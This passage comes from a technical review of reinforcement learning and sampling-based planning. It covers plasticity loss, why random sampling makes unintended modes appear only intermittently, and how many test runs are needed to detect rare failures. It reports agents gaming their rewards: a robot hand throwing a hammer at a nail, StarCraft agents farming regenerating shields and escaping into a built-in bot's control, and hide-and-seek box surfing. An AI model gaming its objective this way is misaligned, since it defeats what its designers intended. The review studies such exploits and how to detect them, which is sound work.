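Researchers still disagree about what causes plasticity loss, and *AltNet* (2025) describes the precise cause as unknown. One recent proposal links it to the shrinking noise that makes new behaviours rare. In *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) analysed PPO for policies that add normally distributed noise to their actions. They proved, under some technical assumptions, that as the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$ shrinks, the typical gradient grows at least as fast as $1/\sigma$ and the curvature of the training objective as $1/\sigma^2$.

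When curvature is high, a gradient is accurate only very close to the current weights, so a large step overshoots. If the noise falls to a tenth of its original size, the curvature rises a hundredfold, and a step size that used to be safe may wreck the policy. Low noise would therefore mean that a policy that has settled firmly into a dive rarely tries anything else, and that when it does, the resulting updates may overshoot. Grieco and colleagues also report that several established remedies for plasticity loss work by indirectly affecting the noise.

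Noise in the environment has less consistent effects. In *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning*, Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026) added noise to the observations and actions of Soft Actor-Critic agents on three simulated control tasks. Noise could speed up plasticity loss on harder tasks but help the network stay plastic on easier ones. The loss was most pronounced early in training, so a network may already be less plastic when an engineer corrects the reward near the end. In the hardest noisy settings, the agents failed mainly because of instability in the critic's training rather than plasticity loss.

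### Legged robots that had to change their behaviour

A closer parallel to a corrected reward comes from Vitchutripop, Quarles and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning*. They trained a simulated ANYmal, a four-legged robot, to walk to goals in front of it, and then moved the goals by 3 metres. The formula stayed the same, but the old behaviour no longer earned the reward for arriving, and the trained policy's success rate fell to zero. They gave several methods 1.5 million steps to adapt:

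| Training after the goals moved | Best success rate | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, updating in batches | 6% | 1% |
| PPO, without 500,000 extra steps on the old goals first | 9% | 1% |
| Updates after every step, standard optimiser (Adam) | 11% | 3% |
| Updates after every step, optimisers that limit the step size | 60–85% | 18–44% |

The four methods in the last row show that a trained network can still learn a substantially different behaviour. Three of them started from the same weights as the failed PPO runs, so those weights could still be trained. Large, poorly controlled updates are a plausible cause of the failures, which would fit the analysis by Grieco and colleagues.

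The comparison is not entirely fair, because the optimisers that limited the step size also spread credit for a reward over earlier actions, and the Adam version did not. PPO makes far fewer updates in 1.5 million steps and might have caught up with more training. Even the successful methods were unsteady, as the gap between their best and average results shows. When Vitchutripop and colleagues moved the goals in a task where a robot arm pushes a cube, all four methods recovered at first, with the best reaching 78%, but then declined to around 20%.

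One possible way to tell in advance whether a network can still learn is to measure the *rank* of its internal signals, which is roughly the number of independent patterns they contain. The networks controlling Dohare and colleagues' failing ants had lost rank. But in *Mind the Phase*, Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues (2026) over-trained walking policies for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, by doubling the number of times that PPO reused each batch of data. In one type of network the rank rose by roughly 25%, but the reward for walking did not improve. They conclude that a higher rank is not in itself a sign of a healthier policy. They did not then train the policies on a new task, so how much plasticity was left is unknown.

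### A patch can lead to another exploit

When retraining does change the behaviour, the policy moves to whichever behaviour now scores highest among those it can reach, which may not be the intended one. Suppose a dive scores 88, a descending spiral 75 and the intended orbit 60. A penalty that lowers the dive's score to 50 makes the spiral the best choice, and someone who had compared only the dive and the orbit would not have foreseen this. At Texas A&M, the altitude penalty turned many crashes into dives that stopped short of the ground.

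Irpan describes a simulated robot hand that was being trained to hammer in a nail. The reward measured how far the nail went in, and the hand punched it in without the hammer. The researchers added a reward for picking up the hammer and retrained the policy. The hand then picked up the hammer and threw it at the nail. This is weak evidence, because Irpan heard the story in a talk and had not seen a video.

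The order is less clear in a better-documented case. Dharna and colleagues collected two first-hand accounts of agents learning to fight small battles in the video game StarCraft II, with each agent controlling one unit. In Mikayel Samvelyan's account, the agents earned reward for damaging the enemy's health or shields. The shields of one faction, the Protoss, recover over time, so the agents learned to avoid killing these enemies, wait for the shields to recover and damage the shields again.

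In the other account, by Jakob Foerster, the reward was rising and the researchers thought training was going well. When they looked at the battles, they saw that the agents had left the area where the learned policies controlled them. The game's built-in program, which was good at fighting, then took over their units. The team changed the rule at the boundary so that this no longer happened.

Dharna and colleagues say the agents escaped after the researchers had patched the shield exploit, but Foerster places the escape in the first experiments, before the team had added any rewards for intermediate progress such as damage. If Foerster is right, fixing the shields cannot have caused the escape. The two accounts still show that one environment contained at least two unrelated exploits, one in the reward and one in the software around the game, so correcting either would have left the other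 available.

In hide-and-seek, too, the agents discovered new exploits such as box surfing after the designers had stopped the hiders from running away. That fix contributed to the new exploits only by keeping the game going long enough for the agents to find them.

### When a small change is enough

Some exploits disappear at the first attempt to correct them. Dharna and colleagues quote Whidden's 2024 account of training an agent to play the video game Pokémon Red. Whidden rewarded the agent for seeing new screens, to encourage it to explore. The program compared each screen with those it had stored and gave a reward if none was similar enough. The agent left the first building but then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing slightly different screens. Whidden raised the threshold for counting a screen as new, and the agent went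 on to explore the rest of the map.

This case had almost none of the difficulties that make the others hard. The new threshold stopped the animations from earning repeated rewards, whereas a small penalty would only have reduced those rewards. The agent could already walk to new places, since it had reached the town that way. Walking on earned a reward within moments, so the critic did not have to link it to a much later reward. Nothing bad happened to the agent when it took a few steps away from the flowers, so there was also no equivalent of the half-standing humanoid.

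The winged robot in Gothenburg, which stopped standing on its wing tips without any change to its score, had some of the same advantages. The diving aircraft had almost none, because its policy had never flown an orbit and the reward for one came very late.

If the intended behaviour earns a higher return but the old one persists, engineers can look for the cause by training a new network from scratch on the corrected reward. If the new network also learns to dive, the intended behaviour is probably too hard to find from a random start, and the old weights are not the main problem. If it learns to orbit instead, something in the old policy, critic or buffer was holding training back. Engineers can then give the new network the old buffer, with the rewards recalculated, to help separate the effect of the weights from that of the data, as Nikishin and colleagues did.

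In the two-mode model, retraining from scratch helps only if the new policy is more likely than the old one to produce the intended behaviour. A policy that has learned to dive may almost never orbit, but a random policy can barely keep an aircraft level, so it might orbit even less often.

None of these studies compares further training of the old network with a fresh start after correcting a faulty reward. Whidden does not report whether the Pokémon agent kept its old weights, and Vitchutripop and colleagues did not train a new network on the moved goals. The nearest direct comparison is an image-recognition experiment by Dohare and colleagues. They taught a network 100 categories, five at a time, and at each stage trained another network from scratch on the same categories. The experienced network was more accurate at first, but it lost this advantage by about 40 categories and was 5%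 less accurate than the one trained from scratch by the end.

This suggests that keeping the weights might work better for a single correction to a briefly trained policy, and discarding them might work better for a long series of corrections. But an image classifier is trained on the right answer for every picture, even when its own output is wrong, whereas a policy gets no information about the reward for an orbit unless it tries one.

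## Why random sampling makes a behaviour appear only sometimes

A controller may orbit its target in nine flights and dive in the tenth, even with the same weights and reward. Many policies and planners use random numbers to choose their actions, and a small random difference early in a run can determine which behaviour follows.

### Random actions in a learned policy

A stochastic policy adds new random noise, usually drawn from a normal distribution, to its average action at every step. Most of this noise has no lasting effect because later actions correct it. The noise matters when the robot is near the boundary between two modes, where small deviations grow.

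Suppose a robot is balanced between tipping left and tipping right. Any lean grows by 10% per step, and each action adds a random push of the same typical size. At the start, the two outcomes are equally likely. After ten steps, which take a fifth of a second at 50 actions per second, the robot ends up on the side it is already leaning towards in about 87% of runs. After 20 steps, it does so in about 95%. The early pushes largely settle the outcome because their effects have longer to grow.

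Some modes also have a point past which the aircraft cannot recover, like the invented dive. If one elevator command at least 3.5 standard deviations below the average were enough to start the dive, such a command would come up about once in 4,300 draws, and a flight of 1,000 steps would have a 21% chance of including one. With half the noise, the same command would be 7 standard deviations below the average and would come up about once in 800 billion draws. A real aircraft has inertia, so it would probably take several bad commands in a row to start the dive, but the frequency of dives would still depend heavily on the amount of noise.

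Engineers often turn the noise off after training and run the average action. This hides the behaviour in both examples, so the robot stays balanced and the aircraft never dives. It can also remove a movement the designers wanted, as with Bora's humanoid, which lifted its foot during training only because of the noise at its ankle.

Always taking the policy's average action, instead of sampling, can also cause unintended behaviour. A policy without memory or noise repeats the same action whenever it is in exactly the same situation, so a robot stuck against an obstacle may stay there indefinitely. If the training noise gave it a 1% chance of getting free at each step, it would get free within 200 steps 87% of the time, and an observer would see only a short pause. Tests therefore show how the controller will behave in deployment only if they use the noise setting it will have there.

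### Three ways to choose from random samples

A sampling planner draws new random action sequences every time it searches. In planning, the objective is usually written as a cost $J$ to be minimised, which is the reward with its sign reversed, summed over a short future period called the horizon.

The simplest method is *predictive sampling*, which Howell, Gileadi and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Sampling*, built into an open-source planning program called MuJoCo MPC. It represents a plan as a curve through a few points and repeats the following steps:

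1. Make $N-1$ copies of the current plan and add normally distributed noise to the points of each copy.
2. Simulate all $N$ plans, including the unchanged one, from the robot's present state.
3. Keep the plan with the lowest total cost.
4. Carry out the current action from that plan while the next search runs.

One search took between 1 and 20 milliseconds in Howell and colleagues' examples, which included a simulated humanoid that could get up from the floor. They intended the method only as a baseline, but it was surprisingly competitive with planners that use gradients.

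The *cross-entropy method* learns from several good samples at once. It draws $N$ sequences from a normal distribution and selects the best, perhaps a tenth of them, as the elite. It then centres the distribution on the elite's average, adjusts its width to match their spread, and draws again. After a few rounds, nearly all the samples come from one region.

*Model predictive path integral control*, or MPPI, uses every sample but gives the cheaper ones more weight. Poyrazoglu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Guided Exploratory Trajectory Optimization for Sampling-Based Model Predictive Control*, write its update as

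$$\bar{U} \leftarrow \bar{U} + \frac{\sum_{l} w^{(l)} \eta^{(l)}}{\sum_{l} w^{(l)}}, \qquad w^{(l)} = \exp\left(-\frac{J^{(l)}}{\lambda}\right)$$

Here $\bar{U}$ is the current plan, $\eta^{(l)}$ is the noise added to make sample $l$, and $J^{(l)}$ is that sample's cost. The *temperature* $\lambda$ controls how strongly the average favours cheap samples. With a very low temperature, almost all the weight goes to the single best sample, and MPPI behaves like predictive sampling. (Howell and colleagues describe predictive sampling as MPPI with "infinite temperature", which is the opposite convention.)

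The choice of method determines how much one lucky sample can change the plan. Suppose that one sequence out of 1,000 has hit on an exploit that costs 10 less than the other 999, which all cost the same. Predictive sampling adopts it immediately. In the cross-entropy method with an elite of 100, it contributes only 1% of the new average. In MPPI, its share of the weight depends on the temperature:

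| Temperature | Share of the weight on the exploit |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 13% |
| 1 | 96% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% |

Poyrazoglu and colleagues used a temperature of 0.001. By their formula, a sequence whose cost is 0.01 higher than the best one's gets about 1/22,000 of the weight, so one sample can change the whole plan.

### The chance of finding an unintended mode

Let $q$ be the chance that one random sequence reaches the unintended mode. The chance that at least one of $N$ independent sequences reaches it is

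$$1-(1-q)^N$$

If each randomly sampled sequence independently has a probability $q = 0.0005$ (one in 2,000) of reaching a mode, the chance that at least one sequence reaches it is about 5% for 100 sequences, 39% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. The same mode can therefore appear rarely, intermittently or in almost every search, depending on how many sequences are sampled.

The sequence must also score better than the others. A larger search helps the intended mode as well, because it finds better versions of the intended behaviour. As an illustration, let ordinary sequences have normally distributed returns with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10, and compare an exploit that returns 150 with one that returns 130. For a planner that picks the single best sequence, the chances per search are:

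| Sequences per search | Includes the exploit | Picks it if it returns 150 | Picks it if it returns 130 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 39% | 39% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99% | almost 0% |

The stronger exploit becomes more frequent as the search grows. The weaker one becomes more frequent at first and then disappears, because at least one of 10,000 ordinary sequences nearly always returns more than 130. More computing power thus favours an exploit only if it beats the best ordinary behaviour the search can find.

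Planners also search many times in an episode. A planner that drew 100 sequences every 20 milliseconds would draw 5,000 in one second. If the mode stayed within reach for that second, the chance of finding it would rise from 5% for a single search to 92%. An exploit available for only a fraction of a second, perhaps as a robot's foot passes over a step, can be found in fewer searches and so appears in fewer runs.

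In practice, $q$ changes with the robot's state and the current plan, and it is very sensitive to the size of the noise. Suppose a sequence reaches the mode when the noise on one point of the plan exceeds a threshold, which happens with probability 0.0005. The chance of finding the mode with 1,000 sequences is then 39%. Reducing the noise by 20% would cut that chance to 2%, and increasing the noise by 25% would raise it to 99%. An engineer who adjusts the noise to make the motion smoother could therefore unknowingly turn an occasional exploit into a regular one.

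The horizon affects which mode scores best. In the example of the dive and the orbit, the dive earns more in total over any horizon shorter than 600 steps. Poyrazoglu and colleagues' planner looked 80 steps ahead. A planner with that horizon would choose the dive every time it found one, so chance would affect only when the dive began. Howell and colleagues suggest adding an estimate of the cost beyond the horizon, which could correct this bias if the estimate were accurate.

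### Ten runs of the same task

Poyrazoglu and colleagues' experiments show how much outcomes can vary on the same task. They placed a simulated vehicle at the centre of an 8-by-8-metre area, with a plan to drive straight ahead, and gave it six goals in turn. Each planner had ten attempts at each goal and a budget of 2,048 sampled trajectories. The start, the goal and the obstacles did not change between attempts, so the random samples are the obvious source of any difference.

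Plain MPPI always reached the three goals in front of the vehicle. Among obstacles, it reached one of the goals behind the vehicle in eight of ten attempts, another in three, and the goal directly behind in none. Someone who watched only one attempt at the second of these goals would have had a 30% chance of concluding that the planner could reach it.

In the failed runs, the planner was stuck in a local optimum and would have scored better on its objective by reaching the goal, so these runs are not examples of reward hacking. But they show experimentally that chance can determine which of several modes a planner follows, and the same process would determine whether it followed an exploit.

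Their own planner, UGE-MPC, spreads its candidate trajectories apart before refining the best one with MPPI. It reached five of the six goals among obstacles in all ten attempts, and the sixth in nine. In a second test, with ten runs in each of five unfamiliar environments, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for plain MPPI. On a real one-fifth-scale truck, MPPI got trapped in all five trials and UGE-MPC in none.

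Spreading the samples raises $q$ for modes far from the current plan, which is why it helped the vehicle turn round. It would do the same for an unintended mode, so if the cost function has a loophole, a planner that explores better should find it more often. These experiments did not include such a loophole.

### Warm starting keeps a discovered mode alive

Planners usually start each search from the previous plan. They drop the action just carried out, add a new one at the end and sample around the result. This is called *warm starting*. Howell and colleagues report that it helps a lot, because the planner only has to adjust the old plan to the new state and can develop a good plan over many searches.

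Warm starting also lets a rare discovery become a sustained behaviour. Suppose an exploit takes 40 consecutive searches to carry out, and the planner finds it in 39% of searches. If every search started afresh, the planner would almost never find it all 40 times. It would make a few isolated movements towards the exploit and then do something else. Even with a 99% chance per search, it would complete the exploit only 67% of the time. With a warm start, the planner needs to find the exploit only once, because predictive sampling always includes the existing plan among the candidates. The exploit then continues until the planner finds a plan that scores better or the situation changes.

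As a result, the average time a planner takes to enter an unintended mode can be very different from the time it takes to leave. If it has a 5% chance per search of entering the mode and a 0.1% chance of leaving, it will take an average of 20 searches to enter and 1,000 to leave. At 50 searches a second, that is 0.4 seconds to enter and 20 seconds to leave. Over a long run, the planner would spend about 98% of its time in the mode. In a run of a quarter of a second, it would have a roughly even chance of never entering it.

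A poor warm start can also keep a planner from finding a mode. In the test with goals behind the vehicle, the initial plan was to drive straight ahead, and MPPI's samples stayed close to it. Engineers can reduce the starting plan's influence by adding more noise to it. In *Unified Generation-Refinement Planning*, Mizuta and Leung (2025) write that a little noise gives smooth and predictable motion, while more noise produces a wider range of candidates, which helps when the surroundings change quickly. They used a fixed amount of noise and suggest adapting it during the run.

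### Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one

MPPI has a further problem when good plans fall into separate groups. Suppose a robot is heading straight for a post. Steering fully right counts as +1 and fully left as −1, and the robot needs at least 0.8 in either direction to miss. If half the samples go each way and the left-hand route costs $\Delta$ more, the average steering is

$$\tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{2\lambda}\right)$$

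This reaches 0.8 only when $\Delta$ is at least 2.2 times the temperature. If $\Delta$ is smaller, the two groups cancel each other and the robot drives into the post, even though every sample would have missed it.

If ten samples have equal costs and each is as likely to go left as right, there is about a 2% chance that at least nine go the same way and the average misses the post. With 1,000 samples, the split between left and right is nearly always too even for the average to miss, so a bigger search would make the collision more likely.

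Standard MPPI carries out an average of its sampled plans without first evaluating that average. A planner that does this can show a behaviour that none of its samples contained, so searching the samples for an exploit would not reveal it. Predictive sampling avoids this problem because it carries out a plan that it has simulated.

Mizuta and Leung measured the effect on a robot moving through crowds. A network trained on recorded pedestrian paths proposed 200 trajectories, which tended to form groups passing through different gaps between people. In one version, MPPI averaged all of them. In another, the planner selected the most promising trajectories, refined each one separately with MPPI and carried out the one that scored best. In a simulated crowd of 20 people who reacted to the robot, separate refinement roughly halved the collision rate, both with exact positions and with small random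 errors added to them.

MPPI failed to reach the goal directly behind Poyrazoglu and colleagues' vehicle, which they attribute to the samples staying too close to the initial plan. Left and right turns, which are equally good for this goal, could also have cancelled in the average, but this explanation is less likely because the temperature was so low that one sample would usually have dominated.

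### Planners that keep several modes

A planner can avoid averaging by carrying several distinct plans forward from one search to the next. Long, Solak and Ajoudani (2026), in *Multimodal MPC via Bayesian Set Optimization for Dynamic Manipulation*, did this for a robot swinging a rope to make its tip follow a path. Their planner, BM2PC, keeps three plans, chosen for low cost, closeness to the previous plans and how much the tip's predicted paths differ from one another. It carries out the plan with the lowest cost and starts the next search from all three.

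They tested it in simulation with a tall post in the way, so that the rope had to pass on one side or the other. Between 0.65 and 0.90 seconds before the rope was due to pass, a second obstacle appeared on the side that the planner preferred. They used ten random seeds and compared three versions:

| Version | Success | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Three plans, chosen partly for diversity | 64.3% | 25.2% |
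| Three plans, chosen without regard to diversity | 47.0% | 35.7% |
| One plan | 45.2% | 39.3% |

Keeping three plans helped little unless the planner also rewarded diversity, because the best-scoring candidates tend to be nearly identical. The full version recovered more often because it usually had a plan for the unblocked side ready, but it still failed in more than a third of the trials.

In the same way, an exploit could remain available to a planner like this without being used. It might score slightly worse than the intended plan and never appear in ordinary tests, but the planner could choose it when an obstacle lowered the intended plan's score below the exploit's. This follows from how the method works, but Long and colleagues did not test it.

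### Hysteresis

When two modes score nearly the same, a planner may switch back and forth between them. Venkatesh, Bianchini and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Global Contact-Implicit MPC via Sampling and Local Complementarity*, encountered this with a robot arm that pushes objects into position. In every control loop, their planner samples a few places where the arm could start pushing and estimates a score for each. Always choosing the best score made the arm keep switching, mainly because the estimates varied from one loop to the next. They added *hysteresis*, a rule that keeps the current choice unless another is clearly better. To stop the arm from continuing a useless push, they also forced it to move elsewhere if the object made no progress for a set time.

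Lee, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control*, give an exact rule for a vehicle that has to choose on which side to pass each obstacle. It keeps the previous mode if

$$J_{\text{prev}} \le J_{\text{best}} + 0.2\,\max\left(\frac{J_{\text{prev}} + J_{\text{best}}}{2},\, 1\right)$$

where $J_{\text{best}}$ is the cost of the cheapest mode. If the cheapest mode costs 10, the vehicle continues with its previous mode as long as that costs no more than about 12.2.

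This rule makes an exploit harder to start and harder to stop. If the intended mode has a cost of 10, an exploit needs a cost below about 8.2 to displace it, which filters out small and temporary advantages. Once established, the exploit can continue with a cost up to 22% higher than the intended mode's. An engineer who raised the exploit's cost from 8 to 12 mid-run would see no change and might conclude that the penalty had failed, although the same penalty could work after a restart. Hysteresis thus makes each run steadier but can increase the differences between runs, because whichever mode becomes established first tends to stay.

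Comparing a new mode with the previous one can also preserve a mistake. To save computing time, Lee and colleagues trained a neural network to propose one mode, which the rule then compared with the previous mode. Some simpler networks kept proposing a side where the gap was too narrow. Because the previous mode had come from the same network, both candidates led to that gap, and the vehicle stayed in front of it until the 150-second time limit.

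### Differences that random sampling does not explain

Lee and colleagues' planner succeeded in only 90 of 100 randomly generated traffic scenes. The more computationally demanding method it imitates, which compares all 16 combinations of sides, succeeded in 97. The planner does not sample random action sequences, and it received exact measurements in these simulations, so the variation in its results came from the traffic.

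Starting conditions can make a behaviour look random in the same way. With a discount factor of 0.99, the invented dive earns a higher discounted return than the orbit from any height that lets the dive last more than about 109 steps. If flights start at random heights up to the original 400-step height, a policy that always takes the better option will dive in about 73% of them. Recording the starting height would make it possible to predict which option the policy takes.

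Small changes in the surroundings can switch a controller from one mode to another. Lee and colleagues gradually moved one obstacle away from its neighbour and kept everything else fixed. The exhaustive planner changed the side on which it passed when the gap was between 3.22 and 3.54 metres. Near such a switching point, sensor noise can determine the outcome. If the switch happens at 3.4 metres and the real gap is 3.3, a sensor with a standard error of 0.1 metres will give a reading above 3.4, and so change the decision, about 16% of the time.

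Friction had a similarly abrupt effect in *Physics Embedded Neural Network Vehicle Model and Applications in Risk-Aware Autonomous Driving* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2022). A form of MPPI drove a simulated car round a circular track, using a neural network to predict its motion. The car completed all ten laps with a friction coefficient of 0.55, five at 0.5 and none at 0.45. With a network that had tyre physics built in, it completed all ten laps at 0.5 and two at 0.45. Tests of either version on only the grippier surfaces would have missed these failures.

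The policy's weights are another source of variation. *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) examines the *return landscape*, the relation between a policy's weights and its return, in simulated robot control. It reports that common training algorithms pass through regions where a single update can lead to a wide range of returns. Two copies of a policy saved one update apart may therefore differ in how often they fail, even if training seems to have levelled off.

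How busy the computer is can also affect whether a behaviour appears. In Howell and colleagues' program, the planner searches as fast as it can while the robot keeps moving. A busy processor completes fewer searches per second, so two runs with the same settings may differ in how many searches they complete. Fixing the random seed would not remove this difference.

### A planner that broke its robot's limits in most runs

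Venkatesh and colleagues provide the closest experimental example of an intermittent unwanted behaviour. To compare their method with predictive sampling, they used MuJoCo MPC to control a simulated arm that had to turn a jack-shaped object to a series of random target positions. They tuned the setup with some care, including tightening the limits on the planner's commands to prevent wild motions.

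MuJoCo MPC reached all 34 targets, but in 25 of these runs the arm exceeded at least one hardware limit, such as its maximum joint speed, its maximum torque or the edge of its workspace. Raising the penalty for moving the arm's tip quickly made the planner slower to reach its targets and did not prevent the violations. Venkatesh and colleagues considered MuJoCo MPC unsafe to run on the real robot. Their own planner completed 26 simulated runs without exceeding a limit.

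One reason is probably that the planner's model left out most of the arm. It treated the tip as an object that could move freely in three dimensions, and a separate controller then worked out the joint movements. The planner could therefore give the same score to a plan that would overload a joint and one that would not. This resembles the camera reward that ignored altitude, except that here the omission was largely in the model.

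The example does not isolate the effect of random sampling, because each run had a different target and some targets may have required more violent movements than others. Exceeding a limit is also a less distinct behaviour than a dive or a hip slide. A better experiment would make a known exploit available, repeat one target many times, as Poyrazoglu and colleagues did, and count how often the planner used the exploit at different search sizes. None of the planning studies described here did that, so the predicted frequencies of exploits are inferred from arithmetic and from how the algorithms work.

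### More computing power and apparent fixes

Some evidence shows that computing power can change which behaviour appears. Howell and colleagues' simulated four-legged robot often struggled to climb a steep slope when the planner ran on a slower machine, but it could make the climb when the simulation was slowed down to give the planner more time to search. The designers wanted this behaviour, but extra searching would also help a planner find a strong exploit. A controller that behaved well on a laptop may therefore misbehave on a faster computer, even with the same cost function and code.

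This also makes it easy to misjudge a correction. If an exploit appears in 39% of runs, there is a 22% chance that it will be absent from the next three runs even after an ineffective change. If it appears in 5% of runs, it is more likely than not to be absent from ten runs in a row. A change can also make the exploit less frequent without closing the loophole, for example by reducing the noise or the number of samples, and the exploit may return when someone restores the old settings.

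Engineers can compare returns before retraining a policy, and they can check a planner's corrected cost in the same way. This is more direct than waiting for the behaviour to recur. If a recorded exploit still has a lower cost than a good example of the intended behaviour from the same state, the planner will choose the exploit over that example whenever it samples both, even if the exploit has not appeared in any run since the correction.

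## Finding and counting rare behaviours

A plot of average reward cannot reveal an unintended behaviour that earns high reward, as with the diving aircraft at Texas A&M. A behaviour that earns low reward can also go unnoticed if it is rare. If one flight in 1,000 earns nothing and the others earn about 100, the average falls by only about 0.1, which could easily be lost in the normal variation between batches of flights.

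Carmel and Katz (2023) point out in *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* that two policies with similar rewards can behave quite differently. One policy they studied, Aurora, controls how fast a computer sends data over a network. It generally performs well, but it sometimes slows down when network conditions are nearly perfect. To find these mistakes without using the reward, Carmel and Katz searched Aurora's records for moments when it cut its sending rate even though delays were very short and almost no data was being lost.

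### Measures kept out of training

The behaviours described so far suggest similar measures for aircraft and robots:

| Unwanted behaviour | Measure that would reveal it |
|---|---|
| Diving at the target | Most height lost in any five seconds |
| Never completing an orbit | Angle travelled around the target |
| Sliding on the hips | Share of time that anything but the feet touches the floor |
| Shuffling along upside down | Time with the torso inverted |
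| Twisting the waist as far as it goes | Share of time that any joint is at its limit |

Measuring an amount is often more informative than recording a yes or no. Counting crashes would have missed the Texas A&M dives that stopped short of the ground, but measuring the height lost would have revealed them.

These measures have to stay out of the reward, the termination conditions and the curriculum gates, or training may start to optimise them. Choosing which saved policy to keep is also a form of optimisation. Suppose 20 saved policies all dive in 5% of flights, and engineers test each one 100 times. The lowest measured rate will average about 1.4%. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) warns that some of its lowest failure rates "may be optimistic due to selection". Testing the chosen policy again on new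 flights removes this bias.

Nobody can write a measure for a behaviour they have not imagined, so someone also has to watch recordings. The flights with the highest returns, and some picked at random, are good places to look for exploits. Carmel and Katz only ask an expert to mark individual actions as good or bad. They then use these marks to train a decision tree, which classifies actions through a series of simple tests, to flag similar actions elsewhere.

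### How many runs a test needs

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction $p$ of independent runs, the chance that $n$ runs contain no example is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a behaviour does not appear in $n$ runs, engineers can be 95% confident that its rate is below about $3/n$, because any higher rate would have produced at least one example more than 95% of the time. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For 99% confidence, the bound is about $4.6/n$.

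| Clean runs | Upper limit on the rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

It takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand behaviour at least once. Tests on robots are usually much smaller. According to *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), practical constraints often limit tests of robot manipulation to between 10 and 60 trials. Simulation allows more. *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 1,000 flights for each set of test conditions, but even if none of them contained a dive, the true rate of dives could still be 0.3%.

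A single sighting leaves the rate very uncertain. One dive in 300 flights is compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 12,000 to 1 in 54. To estimate a one-in-a-thousand rate to within about 20%, engineers would need to record around 100 dives, which would take about 100,000 flights.

Comparing two controllers also takes many runs. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) calculates that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 60% and 70% requires about 356 independent trials of each policy. By the same standard, showing that a correction has halved the rate of a behaviour that occurred in one flight in a thousand would take about 47,000 flights of each version.

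Scoring partial success can reduce the number of trials needed to establish a difference. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes one that took 80 trials with a pass-or-fail score but 18 with a continuous score. Continuous scoring helps when a correction slightly changes every flight, but it helps much less for a distinct behaviour that occurs in only one flight in 1,000.

### Testing under deployment conditions

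The $3/n$ bound holds only for the conditions tested. A planner's noise, number of samples and processor speed all affect how often it finds an exploit, so the test has to match the deployed machine in all three. It also has to cover the same starting states, because an aircraft that dives only from high altitude will pass a test in which every flight starts low.

The length of each run matters as well. Three hundred clean ten-second runs add up to only 50 minutes of flight. If a dive is equally likely to begin at any moment, this result is compatible with 3.6 dives an hour. A behaviour that takes a minute to develop could not appear in the test.

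The runs also have to be independent. *Physical AI* warns that trials may be correlated if they share a set-up or an operator, or if the robot runs continuously. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* notes that claims about unfamiliar objects depend on the number of objects tested rather than the number of trials. By the same reasoning, 3,000 flights from ten starting positions provide little evidence about other positions. Bora's push test was similarly misleading because every robot was at the same point in its stride.

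### Searching for failures

In random testing, nothing goes wrong in most runs, so a directed search concentrates on difficult situations. *A Simulation Evaluation Suite for Robust Adaptive Quadcopter Control* (2025) uses a simple version, gradually increasing a disturbance such as wind to find the level at which the controller fails. Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation* distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen.

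Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, searched for starting conditions that made controllers fail. One controller, trained for about 300,000 episodes to keep a simulated humanoid standing, let it fall about once in 110,000 attempts. Random testing would have needed about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, more than the training took.

"Rigorous Agent Evaluation: An Adversarial Approach to Uncover Catastrophic Failures" describes a search for rare falls in a simulated humanoid, using a network trained to predict the risk of a fall from the starting pose. The final policy fell too rarely to provide enough training examples, so the network learned from records of earlier training, when falls were more common. The search drew a batch of starting poses, ran the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the humanoid fell,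 which typically took 33 episodes. For a simulated racing car, the search typically took 5 episodes to find a collision, compared with 1,000 for random testing. The median reduction in episodes relative to random testing was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car.

Random testing was also poor at comparing policies. Uesato and colleagues tested 50 versions of the humanoid's policy from different points in training. After 500,000 random episodes, 36 of the versions had never fallen, so the test could not rank them.

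The directed search depends on the final policy failing in similar ways to its earlier versions. This is a reasonable assumption for falls, but an exploit that appears late in training, as box surfing did in hide-and-seek, would leave no examples in the early records. A simpler search reran the starting poses that had caused falls during training. For one of the five humanoids, it found no falls, even though the policy could still fall from other poses.

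### Stress testing a collision-avoidance system

*Adaptive stress testing* searches over what happens during a run. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, applied it to prototypes of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A search program chose the pilots' random manoeuvres step by step and earned the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a near-collision} \\ -d & \text{if it ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

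Here $R_E$ is a fixed reward, $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft, and $p(x \mid s)$ is the probability density of manoeuvre $x$ in state $s$. Adding the logarithms gives the logarithm of the sequence's probability density, so the program favours the most likely sequence that leads to a near-collision.

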